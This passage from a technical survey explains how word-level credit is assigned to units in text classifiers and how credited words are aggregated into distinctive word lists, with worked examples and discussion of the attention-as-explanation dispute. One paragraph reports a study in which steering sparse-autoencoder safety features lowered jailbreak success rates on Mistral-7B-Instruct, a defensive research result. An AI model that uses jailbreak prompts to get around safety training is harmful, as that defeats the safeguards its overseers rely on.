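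*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) handles several layers by working backwards. It starts with the number to be explained and divides it among the inputs of the last step in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each of those shares in the same way, until it reaches the words. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, first applied it to text. If neuron $k$ has $n$ inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_{ik}$ and bias $b_k$, input $i$ contributes $z_{ik} = x_i w_{ik} + b_k/n$ and receives the share

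$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik} + s_k/n}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k} + s_k}\, R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ and $s_k$ is a small constant, 0.01 or −0.01, that prevents division by numbers close to zero. At a max-pooling step, the winner takes everything. A word's credit is the sum over all the entries of its word vector. Apart from rounding, the credits add up to the number at the start.

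Arras and colleagues assigned credit to words starting from the score of a class. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues started from a single unit instead, which gives the word credits needed to summarize that unit. They note that for their convolutional classifiers, this method identifies the same words as the winning n-gram.

In the example, each of the three words absorbs −0.4, a third of the bias. That leaves 0.8 for "not", −0.3 for "a" and 0.9 for "good". The credit for "a" is negative only because of its share of the bias, since its slot score was positive. DeepLIFT, a related method that *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* tested alongside LRP, divides up the difference from a reference text whose word vectors are all zero. Its usual rule would give the same words 0.65, 0.05 and 0.70. Both sets of credits add up to 1.4, so a correct total isn't enough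 to show which division is better.

Arras and colleagues tested LRP by deleting words from newsgroup posts in order of relevance. When they deleted the most relevant words first from correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster with LRP than with *sensitivity analysis*, which scores a word by the squared gradient of the class score. When they deleted the least relevant words first from misclassified posts, LRP raised accuracy, while sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. This was partly because squaring removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether a word supports a class or counts against it. The sign also matters when explaining units, because a word that lowers a unit's activation doesn't belong on a list of words that trigger it.

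The test is less informative about deep networks because its classifier had just one convolutional layer followed by one linear layer, which left few opportunities for error when LRP traced relevance back to the words. LRP also requires access to every weight and intermediate value, and a rule for each kind of operation in the network.

### Removing a word

A rule that works for any architecture is to delete a word, run the network again and see how much the activation falls. With $S_{\setminus t}$ for the text without its word at position $t$, the credit is

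$$c_t = a_j(S) - a_j(S_{\setminus t})$$

This takes one extra run per word. The *omission score* of Kádár and colleagues instead compares the network's whole final vector $\mathbf{h}$ before and after the deletion, as $1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}(S), \mathbf{h}(S_{\setminus t}))$. They used it on a network that matches captions to pictures. For a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, "baby" had a high score, and with that word deleted the best match was a picture of a man lying on a bed. The score measures how much a word matters to the network, but not which units changed or in which direction, so for a single unit one has to subtract its activations.

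In the example, deleting "not" leaves "a good film" and an activation of 0, so "not" gets the full 1.4. Deleting "good" leaves "not a film", which scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 because "not" and the bias cancel out, so "good" gets 0.9. Deleting "a" leaves "not good film" and an activation of 0.7, so "a" gets 0.7 even though its slot score is only 0.1. This is because deleting "a" moves "good" from the third slot, where it scores 1.3, to the second, where it scores 0.3.

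Arras and colleagues avoid this shift in their deletion test by replacing the word vector with zeros, which leaves the other words where they were. Doing the same here gives "not" 1.2, "a" 0.1 and "good" 1.3, so the two versions of the removal rule rank different words first. Neither version is obviously right, because closing the gap changes the positions of other words, while inserting zeros produces an input that may never have occurred in training.

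Removal also miscounts when words depend on each other. With the gap closed, the three credits add up to 3.0, more than twice the activation, because the filter needs both "not" and "good" and each gets credit for the combination. Repetition has the opposite effect. In "not a good film, not a good script", deleting any one word leaves at least one copy of "not a good" intact, so the activation stays at 1.4 and every word gets zero credit. This probably matters more in long documents, which have more room for repetition.

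### A linear model for each sentence

One way to reduce these problems is to remove words in many combinations. LIME, a general method for local explanations, creates copies of a text with random words missing, runs them all, and fits a linear model

$$a_j(\mathbf{z}) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_t \beta_t z_t$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the copy still has word $t$ and 0 if not. The credit of the word is $\beta_t$. LIME normally explains the probability of a class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, fitted it to the activation of a unit in BERT instead, as part of a study of classifiers with sparse final layers. They then averaged over all $K_w$ occurrences of a word $w$ in the validation set:

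$$\hat\beta_w = \frac{1}{K_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \beta_t$$

The 30 words with the highest averages went into the unit's word cloud.

The example sentence has only 16 possible copies, so the fit can use all of them. With blanks for the missing words and equal weight for each copy, "good" gets 0.73, "not" 0.63, "a" 0.08 and "film" 0. The fitted model predicts an activation of 1.1 for the full sentence instead of the true 1.4, because a sum of separate word effects cannot express that the filter needs two words together.

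Longer texts need sampling, which takes a lot of computation. *Human-grounded Evaluations* used 5,000 copies per text, and at that rate the 7,600 test items of AG News would take 38 million runs. Examining more units adds little computation, because one run gives the activations of all of them.

Averaging a word's scores over all its occurrences can hide a strong effect that depends on context. In "a good film" the example filter stays at zero whichever words are missing, so "good" scores zero there. If "good" follows "not a" in one occurrence out of ten, its average drops from 0.73 to about 0.07. Kádár and colleagues' data suggest that such variation is common. The identity of the word alone explained 48% of the variance in omission scores in the part of their network that predicts pictures and 38% in the part that predicts the next word. The remaining variance, more than half in each part,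 came from differences between uses of the same word or from noise.

Averaging also favours rare words, because the average for a word that occurs once is just its credit in that one sentence. Wong and colleagues' published algorithm has no minimum count. Summing the credits instead favours common words.

### Counting every word

The sixth rule gives up on crediting individual words. It collects the documents in which the unit's activation exceeds some threshold $\tau$ and counts all their words:

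$$C_j(w) = \sum_{d\,:\,a_j(d) > \tau} n_d(w)$$

Here $n_d(w)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $d$. The rule requires only one activation per document. In the example it counts "film", which played no part in the activation, as often as "not". For a three-word filter and a typical AG News item, about 40 of the counts would be irrelevant. The rule relies on irrelevant words differing from document to document while relevant ones recur, which fails for words common throughout the corpus, such as "film" in film reviews.

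Still, the rule has the advantage of never leaving out the responsible word. The other rules can credit the wrong part of the document, and counting cannot then recover the right word. Kádár and colleagues use a compromise for recurrent networks. They rank caption fragments, which they call *top K contexts*, that contain only the few words before each peak.

Marzban and Crick score each word in the vocabulary without using any documents. They multiply the word's vector by the weights of the first layer's filters and add up the absolute values of the products. A network they trained from scratch on the top 5% of the vocabulary was about as accurate as the original. However, the score cannot be used to tell which words made a particular unit respond, because it adds up all 32 filters. It also takes absolute values before adding, so contributions of 2 and −2 count as 4 although they cancel in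 the filter.

Scoring words without documents also gives high scores to words that never activate the filter. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' filters, "crt", an old type of screen, scored highly in the first slot but rarely or never appeared next to other high-scoring words. On average, the best n-grams in their corpus scored 30% lower than the best ones possible with the vocabulary.

### Five lists from one sentence

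These are the credits for "not a good film" under the five rules that apply to the filter, with both versions of removal. For the winning n-gram, each word gets the whole phrase's activation.

| Rule | not | a | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning n-gram | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Backward relevance | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Removal, gap closed | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Removal, word blanked | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0 |
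| Local linear model | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Every word counted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using only the top word would label the filter "good" in three rows and "not" in one. Both labels are wrong, and "good" is worse because the filter responds to the negation of "good". Only the winning n-gram preserves the combination of words, provided that whole phrases are listed. For a single convolutional layer, there is little reason to use another method.

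### The dispute over attention weights

The remaining rule applies to networks with an attention layer, such as the capsule network of Wang and colleagues. For a unit that outputs a single number, the activation is $a_j = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is the value the unit receives at position $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight. The rule uses $\alpha_t$ as the credit for position $t$. The network has already computed these weights, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

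Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights don't show why a network made its prediction. They mostly studied classifiers that read the text in both directions with a recurrent network and then apply one attention layer. They first compared the attention weights with gradients. On AG News stories from the World and Business classes, the rank correlation averaged 0.42 for one class and 0.35 for the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The weights agreed similarly weakly with the effects of deleting words. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to 0.77 and 0.75.

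In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights of a trained network while holding everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the network originally put a large weight on "waste". They found a very different set of weights, which emphasized "was", that led to practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if both sets of weights give the same answer, it is misleading to present either as the reason for it.

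Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second test. They objected that a trained part of the network computes the weights, while Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each text separately without showing that any network would produce them. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

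Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though the differences in attention were smaller. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, while its weights differed from the original ones by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.693. But the replacement weights were less useful when given as fixed weights to a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. This classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitator whose attention differed more from the original. So the original weights contained information about which words matter for the task.

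On AG News, they found that a network with equal attention weights at every position scored 0.960, and one with learned weights scored 0.964. They dropped the dataset from their later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The result is a problem for anyone who uses attention weights to explain classifiers on this dataset.

Other work from the period supports a middle position. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports experiments that changed the attention weights in trained classifiers. It concludes that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance, and that rankings based on gradients often did better. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention for this purpose, since saliency methods already measure the importance of inputs directly. It also describes a training method that lowers the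 attention weights on chosen words even though the classifier still relies on them.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) continues the argument by repeating Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention, this time for a model that weighs the sentences of a legal case. It also removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the prediction changes, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to use attention.

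The dispute is partly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter allow that a plausible story may be enough for some purposes. A word summary has to meet a stricter standard because it is meant to identify what actually activates the unit. By that standard, Jain and Wallace's doubts are justified.

### From attention weights to units

The word with the largest attention weight may not be the word that made a unit respond, for two reasons. The first is that a word's contribution also depends on the size of the value being weighted. A weight of 0.8 on a value of 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a value of 3. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for vector size among several proposed fixes. For a capsule, the equivalent is to divide its length among the weighted vectors $\alpha_t \mathbf{v}_t$, in the same way as for the routing shares.

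The second problem is that a word's vector may already contain information about other words. Jain and Wallace suspected this caused their weak correlations, because every state of the recurrent network can depend on the whole text, yet each attention weight is shown next to a single word. For example, a network might read "not a good film" from left to right, and a unit for negated praise might then use attention to combine the states. The state at "good" could already contain information about "not".

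| | not | a | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Value read | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The unit's activation on "not a good film" is 1.52. "Film" has the largest weight, and it still ranks first when each weight is multiplied by the value at that word. But the value at "film" is high only because the network has already processed "not a good". Suppose that without "not", the values for "a", "good" and "film" are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The activation falls to 0.14, so "not" gets a score of 1.38, the size of the drop. Deleting "film" lowers the activation much less. If the weights on the remaining words become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the activation is still 1.04, and "film" gets a score of 0.48.

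Wang and colleagues' capsules largely avoid this second problem, because each vector mixes only words from the phrase that the method stores. The first problem remains, because the method ignores the size of the vectors. The doubt about AG News also remains. If equal attention worked as well in their network as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's, the most attended phrase would reflect an unequal weighting that the classifier doesn't need.

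### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent units are hard to credit even without attention. Kádár and colleagues' network updates each unit $h$ by mixing its old activation with a new candidate $\tilde{h}_t$:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, \tilde{h}_t$$

The network computes a new mixing weight $z_t$ at every word. If the weight stays at 0.1 for five words after "not", 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the activation from "not" remains. Earlier words also affect later candidates and mixing weights, so the formula doesn't split neatly into one term per word.

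Crediting the word at which a unit's activation peaks can be misleading, as one of their units shows. For a caption about broccoli on a plate with potatoes, the unit's activation was modest at "broccoli", dropped during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". The contexts in the corpus that activated it most strongly all contained several foods. The unit seems to respond to a second food after a first, which we would miss if we credited only "potatoes".

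Removing words works better here because it can detect the cause anywhere in the text, but the result depends on where in the text one measures the response. Kádár and colleagues measured it at the end of the sentence. In the part of their network that predicts the next word, words near the end had larger omission scores than earlier ones, as one would expect from a network that gradually overwrites its memory. Adding up such scores over many documents would therefore favour words that tend to come near the end.

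A transformer mixes information between words in every layer. The networks in the attention dispute mostly had one attention layer, whereas BERT-base has 12, each with 12 sets of attention weights. By the later layers, the vector at "film" can contain information from every word in the text, and no single set of weights shows how it got there. Each unit also has a separate activation at every position, so one has to choose which activation to explain before dividing it among the words. Backward relevance is still possible, but the formula above covers only weighted sums. An attention layer multiplies a weight by a value, both of which depend on the text, and dividing the credit between them requires a further convention.

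Removal and the local linear model avoid that choice because they use only the text and the activation. Wong and colleagues could apply their method to BERT without treating attention specially. For transformer units, it is safer to start with one of these two methods and then check a sample of the credited words by blanking them in pairs, since deleting one word at a time can miss repeated words and combinations like "not" and "good".

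## Turning raw counts into distinctive words

When we count the words that a crediting rule picks out as making a unit respond, "the" and "and" usually come out near the top. Crediting rules are noisy, so a word that occurs thousands of times gets some credit by accident, and this credit adds up. The resulting *frequency bias* fills the list with common words even if the unit has no particular connection with them. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) criticizes adding up LIME scores for the same reason, since a word like "the" can rank as very important even when its score in each text is low.

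Most corrections compare the unit's responses to a word with the word's *base rate*, its frequency in the corpus whether or not the unit responds. There are many ways to make this comparison, and different ones can rank the same words in opposite orders.

### Three words, seven scores

Suppose a corpus has $N$ = 100,000 words and a unit responds to $R$ = 1,000 of them. A word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times, and the unit responds to $k_w$ of those occurrences. If the unit responded at random, it would respond to 1% of each word's occurrences.

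| Word | Occurrences | Responses | Responses expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 90 | 60 |
| oil | 200 | 80 | 2 |
| opec | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |

Most readers would guess that this unit detects news about oil, but the raw count puts "the" first.

The crudest remedy is *stop-word removal*, which deletes a fixed list of function words such as "the", "of" and "not". It works here, but a standard list would miss "film" in film reviews. It can also delete words that explain what a filter detects, such as "not" for the negated-praise filter in the previous section.

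*TF-IDF*, a formula from document search, reduces the score of common words instead of deleting them. It multiplies the count by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more documents:

$$\text{TF-IDF}(w) = k_w \ln \frac{D}{D_w}$$

Here $D$ is the number of documents and $D_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 2,500 articles, with "the" in 2,000 of them, "oil" in 100 and "opec" in 4, the scores are 20, 258 and 32. But the factor depends only on the corpus, so two words that each appear in 100 articles and draw 20 responses get the same score, even if one occurs 100 times and the other 1,000 times. One method from 2025 therefore also filters its TF-IDF terms against a set of negative examples.

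The *rate of response*, $k_w / n_w$, uses the base rate directly. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the rate with the unit's overall rate of response and takes the logarithm:

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log_2 \frac{k_w / n_w}{R / N}$$

The unit responds to "opec" 100 times as often as to words in general, which gives a PMI of 6.64. Since $R/N$ is the same for every word, PMI always ranks words in the same order as the rate. The logarithm makes a difference only when PMI is combined with something else, as in the count-weighted score $k_w \times \text{PMI}(w)$. Normalized PMI instead divides PMI by $-\log_2(k_w/N)$, its largest possible value for a word with that many responses. The correlation between "this word is $w$" and "the unit responds" also takes account of both the rate and the count:

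$$r_w = \frac{k_w N - n_w R}{\sqrt{n_w (N - n_w)\, R\, (N - R)}}$$

| Score | the | oil | opec | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 90 | 80 | 5 | the, oil, opec |
| TF-IDF | 20 | 258 | 32 | oil, opec, the |
| Rate | 0.015 | 0.40 | 1.00 | opec, oil, the |
| PMI | 0.58 | 5.32 | 6.64 | opec, oil, the |
| Count × PMI | 53 | 426 | 33 | oil, the, opec |
| Normalized PMI | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.47 | oil, opec, the |
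| Correlation | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.07 | oil, opec, the |

A word's count shows how many of the unit's responses it accounts for, and its rate shows how reliably it activates the unit. A score that combines the two must set a trade-off between them. Count × PMI ranks "the" above "opec" because 90 responses at slightly better than chance outweigh 5 at a perfect rate. Normalized PMI and correlation reverse that order, which seems right for a list meant to show what is distinctive about a unit.

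Researchers still use these formulas, and not only for words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies normalized PMI to pairs of sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that appear together in a dataset unexpectedly often.

### How much five occurrences can show

The perfect rate for "opec" comes from only five occurrences. A unit that responded to the word half the time would have a 1 in 32 chance of responding to all five. An exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.48 to 1, while the interval for "oil" runs from about 0.33 to 0.47. So the unit almost certainly has some connection with "opec", but it could respond to the word anywhere from about half the time to nearly always.

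The problem is much worse for words that occur once. The unit responds to 1% of all words, so about 1% of the words that occur once will get a perfect rate by chance. If the vocabulary contains 5,000 such words, that is about 50 words, enough to fill a word cloud. The confidence interval also assumes that occurrences are independent. When all of a word's occurrences come from one article, they are closer to a single observation.

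The usual remedy is to drop words below a minimum count. A gentler one is to *smooth* the rate by adding $m$ imaginary occurrences of every word, to which the unit responds at its overall rate:

$$\frac{k_w + m R/N}{n_w + m}$$

With $m = 10$, the rate for "opec" falls from 1.00 to 0.34, while the rate for "oil" falls only from 0.40 to 0.38 and ranks first. With $m = 5$, "opec" stays first at about 0.5. One still has to choose between common and rare words, but with smoothing that choice can be reported as the value of $m$.

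### Tests of the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. Two of them, recall and precision, correspond to scores above. Recall is the share of the unit's responses that the description covers. For a single word, this is $k_w / R$, which ranks words exactly as the raw count does. Precision is the rate of response.

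They illustrate the difference with a unit that responds to pictures of pets. "Animal" gets perfect recall, because every pet is an animal, and "dog" gets perfect precision, because the unit responds to every dog. Only measures that combine recall and precision pick out "pet".

Their tests generalize this example. In one, they randomly removed half of the correct labels, which makes a description too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A good measure should score lower in both cases. Recall never fell when they added labels, and precision fell for only 46% of units when they removed them. Correlation passed both tests, falling for more than 99% of units in each. The F1 score and intersection over union, which combine precision and recall, also passed both. A weighted form of PMI was borderline because its results depended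 on its settings.

They also tried the measures on units whose meaning was already known, such as the outputs of a classifier. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outranks every incorrect one, correlation scored highest at 0.88. F1 and intersection over union each scored 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67.

This is good evidence for correlation, but Oikarinen and colleagues scored complete descriptions, whereas a word on a list has to cover only part of what a unit detects. F1 gives "opec" a score of 0.010, below the 0.026 for "the", because "opec" misses the unit's other 995 responses. F1 is therefore better suited to judging a finished list than to choosing its words.

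### A comparison of aggregation formulas

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) compared formulas for turning counts into word lists, using real classifiers. Their lists describe classes rather than units. They began with Anchor, a local explanation method that keeps one word of a text in place and randomly replaces others. If the classifier's prediction stays the same often enough, the word is an *anchor*. For each word and class, they counted how often the word was an anchor ($A^+$) and how often it wasn't ($A^-$), using only the documents that the classifier assigned to that class.

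Three of their formulas came from earlier work. LIME used the square root of the summed scores, which here is $\sqrt{A^+}$ and ranks words in the same order as the raw count. Van der Linden and colleagues proposed the average, $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$, which is a rate. They also proposed multiplying the square-root score by a weight based on *entropy*, which measures how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes. The weight is 1 for the most concentrated words and 0 for the most evenly spread.

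Mor and colleagues added a formula based on a probabilistic model in which some anchors are mistakes. With $a$ for the word's share of all anchors in the class, $b$ for its share of all non-anchors, and $\alpha$ for the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine, the score is

$$\tilde q = \frac{a}{\alpha} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives $2a - b$. For the unit above, with responses in place of anchors, the formula gives "oil" a score of 0.16, "the" 0.12 and "opec" 0.01. The formula lowers the score of common words that are seldom anchors, but a rare word can never score highly because its share $a$ is tiny.

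The experiments used two sets of tweets labelled by sentiment and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not, with between 3,000 and 12,500 test documents each. The main results are for DeBERTa, a transformer, but BERT and logistic regression gave similar results. For each formula, Mor and colleagues took the top 20 words for a class, deleted them from the documents one at a time in order of rank, and measured the average fall in the probability of that class.

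The average did worst. The probabilistic formula consistently had the steepest initial fall, but the square root and the entropy-weighted score were close to it overall. The lists themselves differ more than these results suggest. These are the first five words for toy reviews labelled as not spam, many of which are complaints:

| Formula | Top words |
|---|---|
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment |
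| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains |
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small |

When Mor and colleagues removed stop words, the probabilistic list began with "small", "broke" and "disappointed". The new list is easier to read, but it leaves out "not" and "but", which may well be real evidence of a complaint.

The average did poorly partly because of the test. A document that contains none of the 20 words stays unchanged, so a list of rare words can't lower the mean probability by much, however important those words are where they occur. Van der Linden and colleagues had instead deleted the highest-ranked words present in each document, and in that test the average did best on a two-class task. The two studies also used different classifiers and explanation methods, but the different tests probably explain much of the disagreement.

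The formulas carry over to units if one counts responses instead of anchors. Non-responses should be counted across the whole corpus, because text that leaves a unit inactive is also evidence. If a unit responds to "crude" in oil stories but not in complaints about crude jokes, counting only the documents that activate it would hide the difference. Entropy weighting may be more useful for units than it was for classes. Mor and colleagues found that most words were anchors for at most one class, so the weighting had little effect, but a common word can easily be credited with activating many of a network's units. Their ranking of the formulas may not apply to units at all, because they measured changes in class probabilities. The equivalent test for a unit would measure the fall in its activation.

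### Mutual information for sparse autoencoder features

The most common way to explain a sparse autoencoder feature is to collect the stretches of text that activate it most. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* that frequency bias affects this method too. They model a text as having one slowly changing topic, which influences every choice of word, plus local patterns that come and go. A text of 100 words has one topic but about 100 chances for a local pattern. Sparse autoencoders learn from each position separately, so a feature can mix topic and pattern, and the more frequent patterns dominate the text that activates it. For example, the top text for one feature was five phrases ending in "again".

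Their alternative ignores activating text and chooses words from a fixed vocabulary, in which each word appears once. For feature $c$, they look for the set of $M$ words that maximizes

$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid c)\, \log p(c \mid w)$$

They estimate both probabilities from the dot product of the feature's vector and the vector that the language model uses to output word $w$. A softmax over all words turns this product into $p(w \mid c)$. A softmax over all features turns it into $p(c \mid w)$, so a word that matches every feature gets little weight.

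As printed, the objective gives nearly the maximum score to a word with no connection to the feature. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no score can exceed zero. With probabilities taken from the counts above and logarithms to base 2, a word that never activates the unit scores 0, higher than "oil" at −0.11 and "the" at −0.55. Dividing $p(c \mid w)$ by the feature's overall probability $p(c)$ before taking the logarithm fixes this, and the result ranks words exactly as count × PMI does. The published lists contain mostly related words, so the code presumably doesn't follow the printed formula.

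Wu and colleagues tested the method on 65,536 features from the eighth layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. A GPT-4o model summarized the top ten words for each feature and then, in a separate session, judged how relevant the words were to the summary. Among the features that activated on the validation text, it accepted 67.4% of these explanations. It accepted 59.2% of explanations based on the text that activated each feature most, and 38.8% when a program had trimmed that text to its most important words.

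For all features together, the figures are 67.0%, 23.2% and 15.1%. The gap is much wider here mostly because the two older methods produce nothing for a feature without text that activates it, and the figures imply that only about 39% of the features activated on the validation text. The new method can always produce a list, but nobody has checked the lists for the features that didn't activate against any text.

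The judge also measured only whether the words fit together, so a coherent list could still misdescribe the feature. Conversely, five phrases ending in "again" may accurately describe a feature that detects the word "again".

A further test by Wu and colleagues is more convincing. They used the explanations to pick out safety-related features and kept these active while the model answered. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 81.6% to 73.2%, with a small loss of helpfulness. Features chosen from the trimmed text lowered the rate only slightly, and those chosen from the full text didn't lower it. This makes sense if the word lists describe what a feature leads the model to write, since the method compares features with output vectors. Counting responses in real text is still the more direct way to summarize what activates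 a unit.

### Choices that change a list

The words that appear depend on both the formula and the threshold chosen for counting an activation as a response. If a higher threshold cut the responses in the example to 200, of which 6 were to "the", 60 to "oil" and 5 to "opec", even the raw count would put "oil" first, but weaker responses would no longer be counted. Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the full range of activations did somewhat better than those that divide them into high and low, probably because no single threshold suits every unit.

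A threshold set as a percentage can select irrelevant texts when a neuron rarely responds. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (Mondal, Garodia and colleagues, 2024) used the 1% of product reviews that activated each BERT neuron most. For a neuron that responds to only one review in a thousand, nine tenths of that sample would be irrelevant.

The number of words shown matters because different formulas often rank the same words at the top. In Mor and colleagues' lists for positive coronavirus tweets, the square-root and probabilistic formulas gave the same first eight words, including "hand", "help" and "safe". But the square-root formula's top 20 also included "corona" and "co", which the probabilistic formula ranked around 750th.

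"Co" probably comes from "t.co", the address in shortened Twitter links. Fragments like it are common in summaries of transformers because these models split rarer words into pieces called *subword tokens*. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the trimmed text for one feature was "Final Fant", from the video game series Final Fantasy. If a model splits "opec" into "op" and "ec", the count for "op" will also include pieces of unrelated words, so it is better to rejoin the pieces before counting.

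Different forms of a word can also take up several places in a list. "Love", "loves" and "loved" were three of the top ten words for spam reviews of toys. Merging them makes room for other words and gives rare forms a more reliable rate, but it assumes that the network treats them alike. Mor and colleagues found that classifiers can be sensitive to the exact word. Adding a sentence containing "disappointed" to reviews from the opposite class lowered accuracy by 32%, but using "unsatisfied" instead lowered it by only 2%. It is safer to score each form separately and merge them only for display.

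Every base rate depends on the corpus. If "oil" made up 5% of the words in a collection of energy news, its PMI could be at most 4.3, even for a unit that responded only to "oil". In the example, its PMI is higher, at 5.3, although the unit responds mostly to other words. A unit's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset.

One check is to split the corpus in two and summarize each half separately. Mondal and colleagues did this with labels such as "Color" and "Sound", giving each neuron the labels most frequent in its top reviews, and the labels from the two halves matched 95% of the time. This check rules out labels that depend on a few odd reviews, but it doesn't rule out frequency bias, because a label that fits most product reviews would be assigned to almost any neuron in both halves.

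## Why the tables come out sparse

The frequency matrix of Wang and colleagues shows only one of the several patterns that "sparse" can describe. Some of this sparsity may come from the counting rule rather than the network.

### Three patterns and how to measure them

| Pattern | Measure |
|---|---|
| A unit responds to few inputs | Response rate: the share of documents, or of word positions, that activate the unit |
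| A class relies on few units | Effective number of units |
| A few words dominate a unit's list | Top-ten share: the part of the list's total count that belongs to its ten most frequent words |

The *effective number of units* for class $j$ is the exponential of the entropy of its row:

$$N_j = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s share of the row's total. $N_j$ is 5 if five units have equal shares, and lower if their shares are unequal. A row with counts of 1,500, 300 and 100 has shares of 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05 and an entropy of 0.63, so its effective number $N_j$ is about 1.9. This three-unit row is as concentrated as one split almost evenly between two units.

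Other formulas give somewhat different results. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) divides the square root of the sum of squares by the sum of absolute values. For $n$ equal entries this ratio is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the reciprocal of its square can serve as an effective number. By this measure, the row above has 1.5 effective units instead of 1.9, because squaring gives more weight to the largest count.

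The top-ten share needs a comparison, because a high value can be trivial. If a capsule won only three documents and the method stored three words from each, its list has at most nine words and the share is 100%. The ten most common words make up roughly a quarter of ordinary English text, so a long list may reach a share of 25% from words such as "the" and "of" alone.

The measures are largely independent. A unit that is active in every document can still be the only one a class relies on, and a unit that responds to one document in a thousand may have a word list with hardly any repeated words.

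A frequency matrix can have only a few large cells because its capsules specialise in different classes or because one capsule wins everywhere. If capsule 7 won every document, the AG News matrix would have four large cells and 124 zeros. Each class would have an effective number of 1, even though the capsule had no speciality. Applying the same formula to the column would reveal this, since capsule 7 would have up to 4 effective classes.

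### What the counting rule adds

If the 7,600 AG News test documents were spread evenly over 4 × 32 cells, each cell would hold about 59. If every winner were picked at random, about 95% of the cells would hold between 44 and 75 documents. Chance therefore doesn't explain a matrix with a few very large cells, but a small difference between capsules is enough to produce one.

Suppose two capsules always have routing weights of 0.51 and 0.49 to a class, and the network assigns 1,900 documents to that class. Counting each document only for the capsule with the larger weight gives totals of 1,900 and 0. Adding up the weights gives 969 and 931. Although the network and documents are the same, the effective number of capsules is 1 with the first method and almost exactly 2 with the second.

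The exaggeration depends on how steady the lead is. If the lead still averages 0.02 but has a standard deviation of 0.1 across documents, the stronger capsule wins only about 58% of the time (assuming a normal distribution), and the counts are about 1,100 and 800. A large count in a cell therefore shows that the same capsule wins consistently, but not by how much.

In iCapsNets, some capsules may hold steady leads because the prediction vector for each capsule and class includes a constant, $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_{ij}$, that is the same for every document. A capsule with a favourable constant starts ahead for its class whatever the text contains, and the routing rounds then tend to enlarge small leads. Wang and colleagues don't report how large the trained constants are. One could test their effect by setting all the primary capsules to zero and running the routing on the constants alone. If the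 capsules that win on this empty input also have the large cells, those cells provide little information about the documents.

### Three checks on the matrix

The simplest check is to add up the weights instead of counting winners, but the raw sum is also biased. On AG News, a capsule with no preference has a weight of 0.25 for every class. If one capsule has a weight of 0.95 and the other 31 have 0.25, the summed row has about 30 effective capsules, which obscures the one capsule with a strong preference. Subtracting 0.25 from each weight before adding, and treating negative results as zero, reduces the effective number of capsules to 1. The two capsules at 0.51 and 0.49 still come out almost equal. Adding up each capsule's share of the class vector's length would also avoid the problem.

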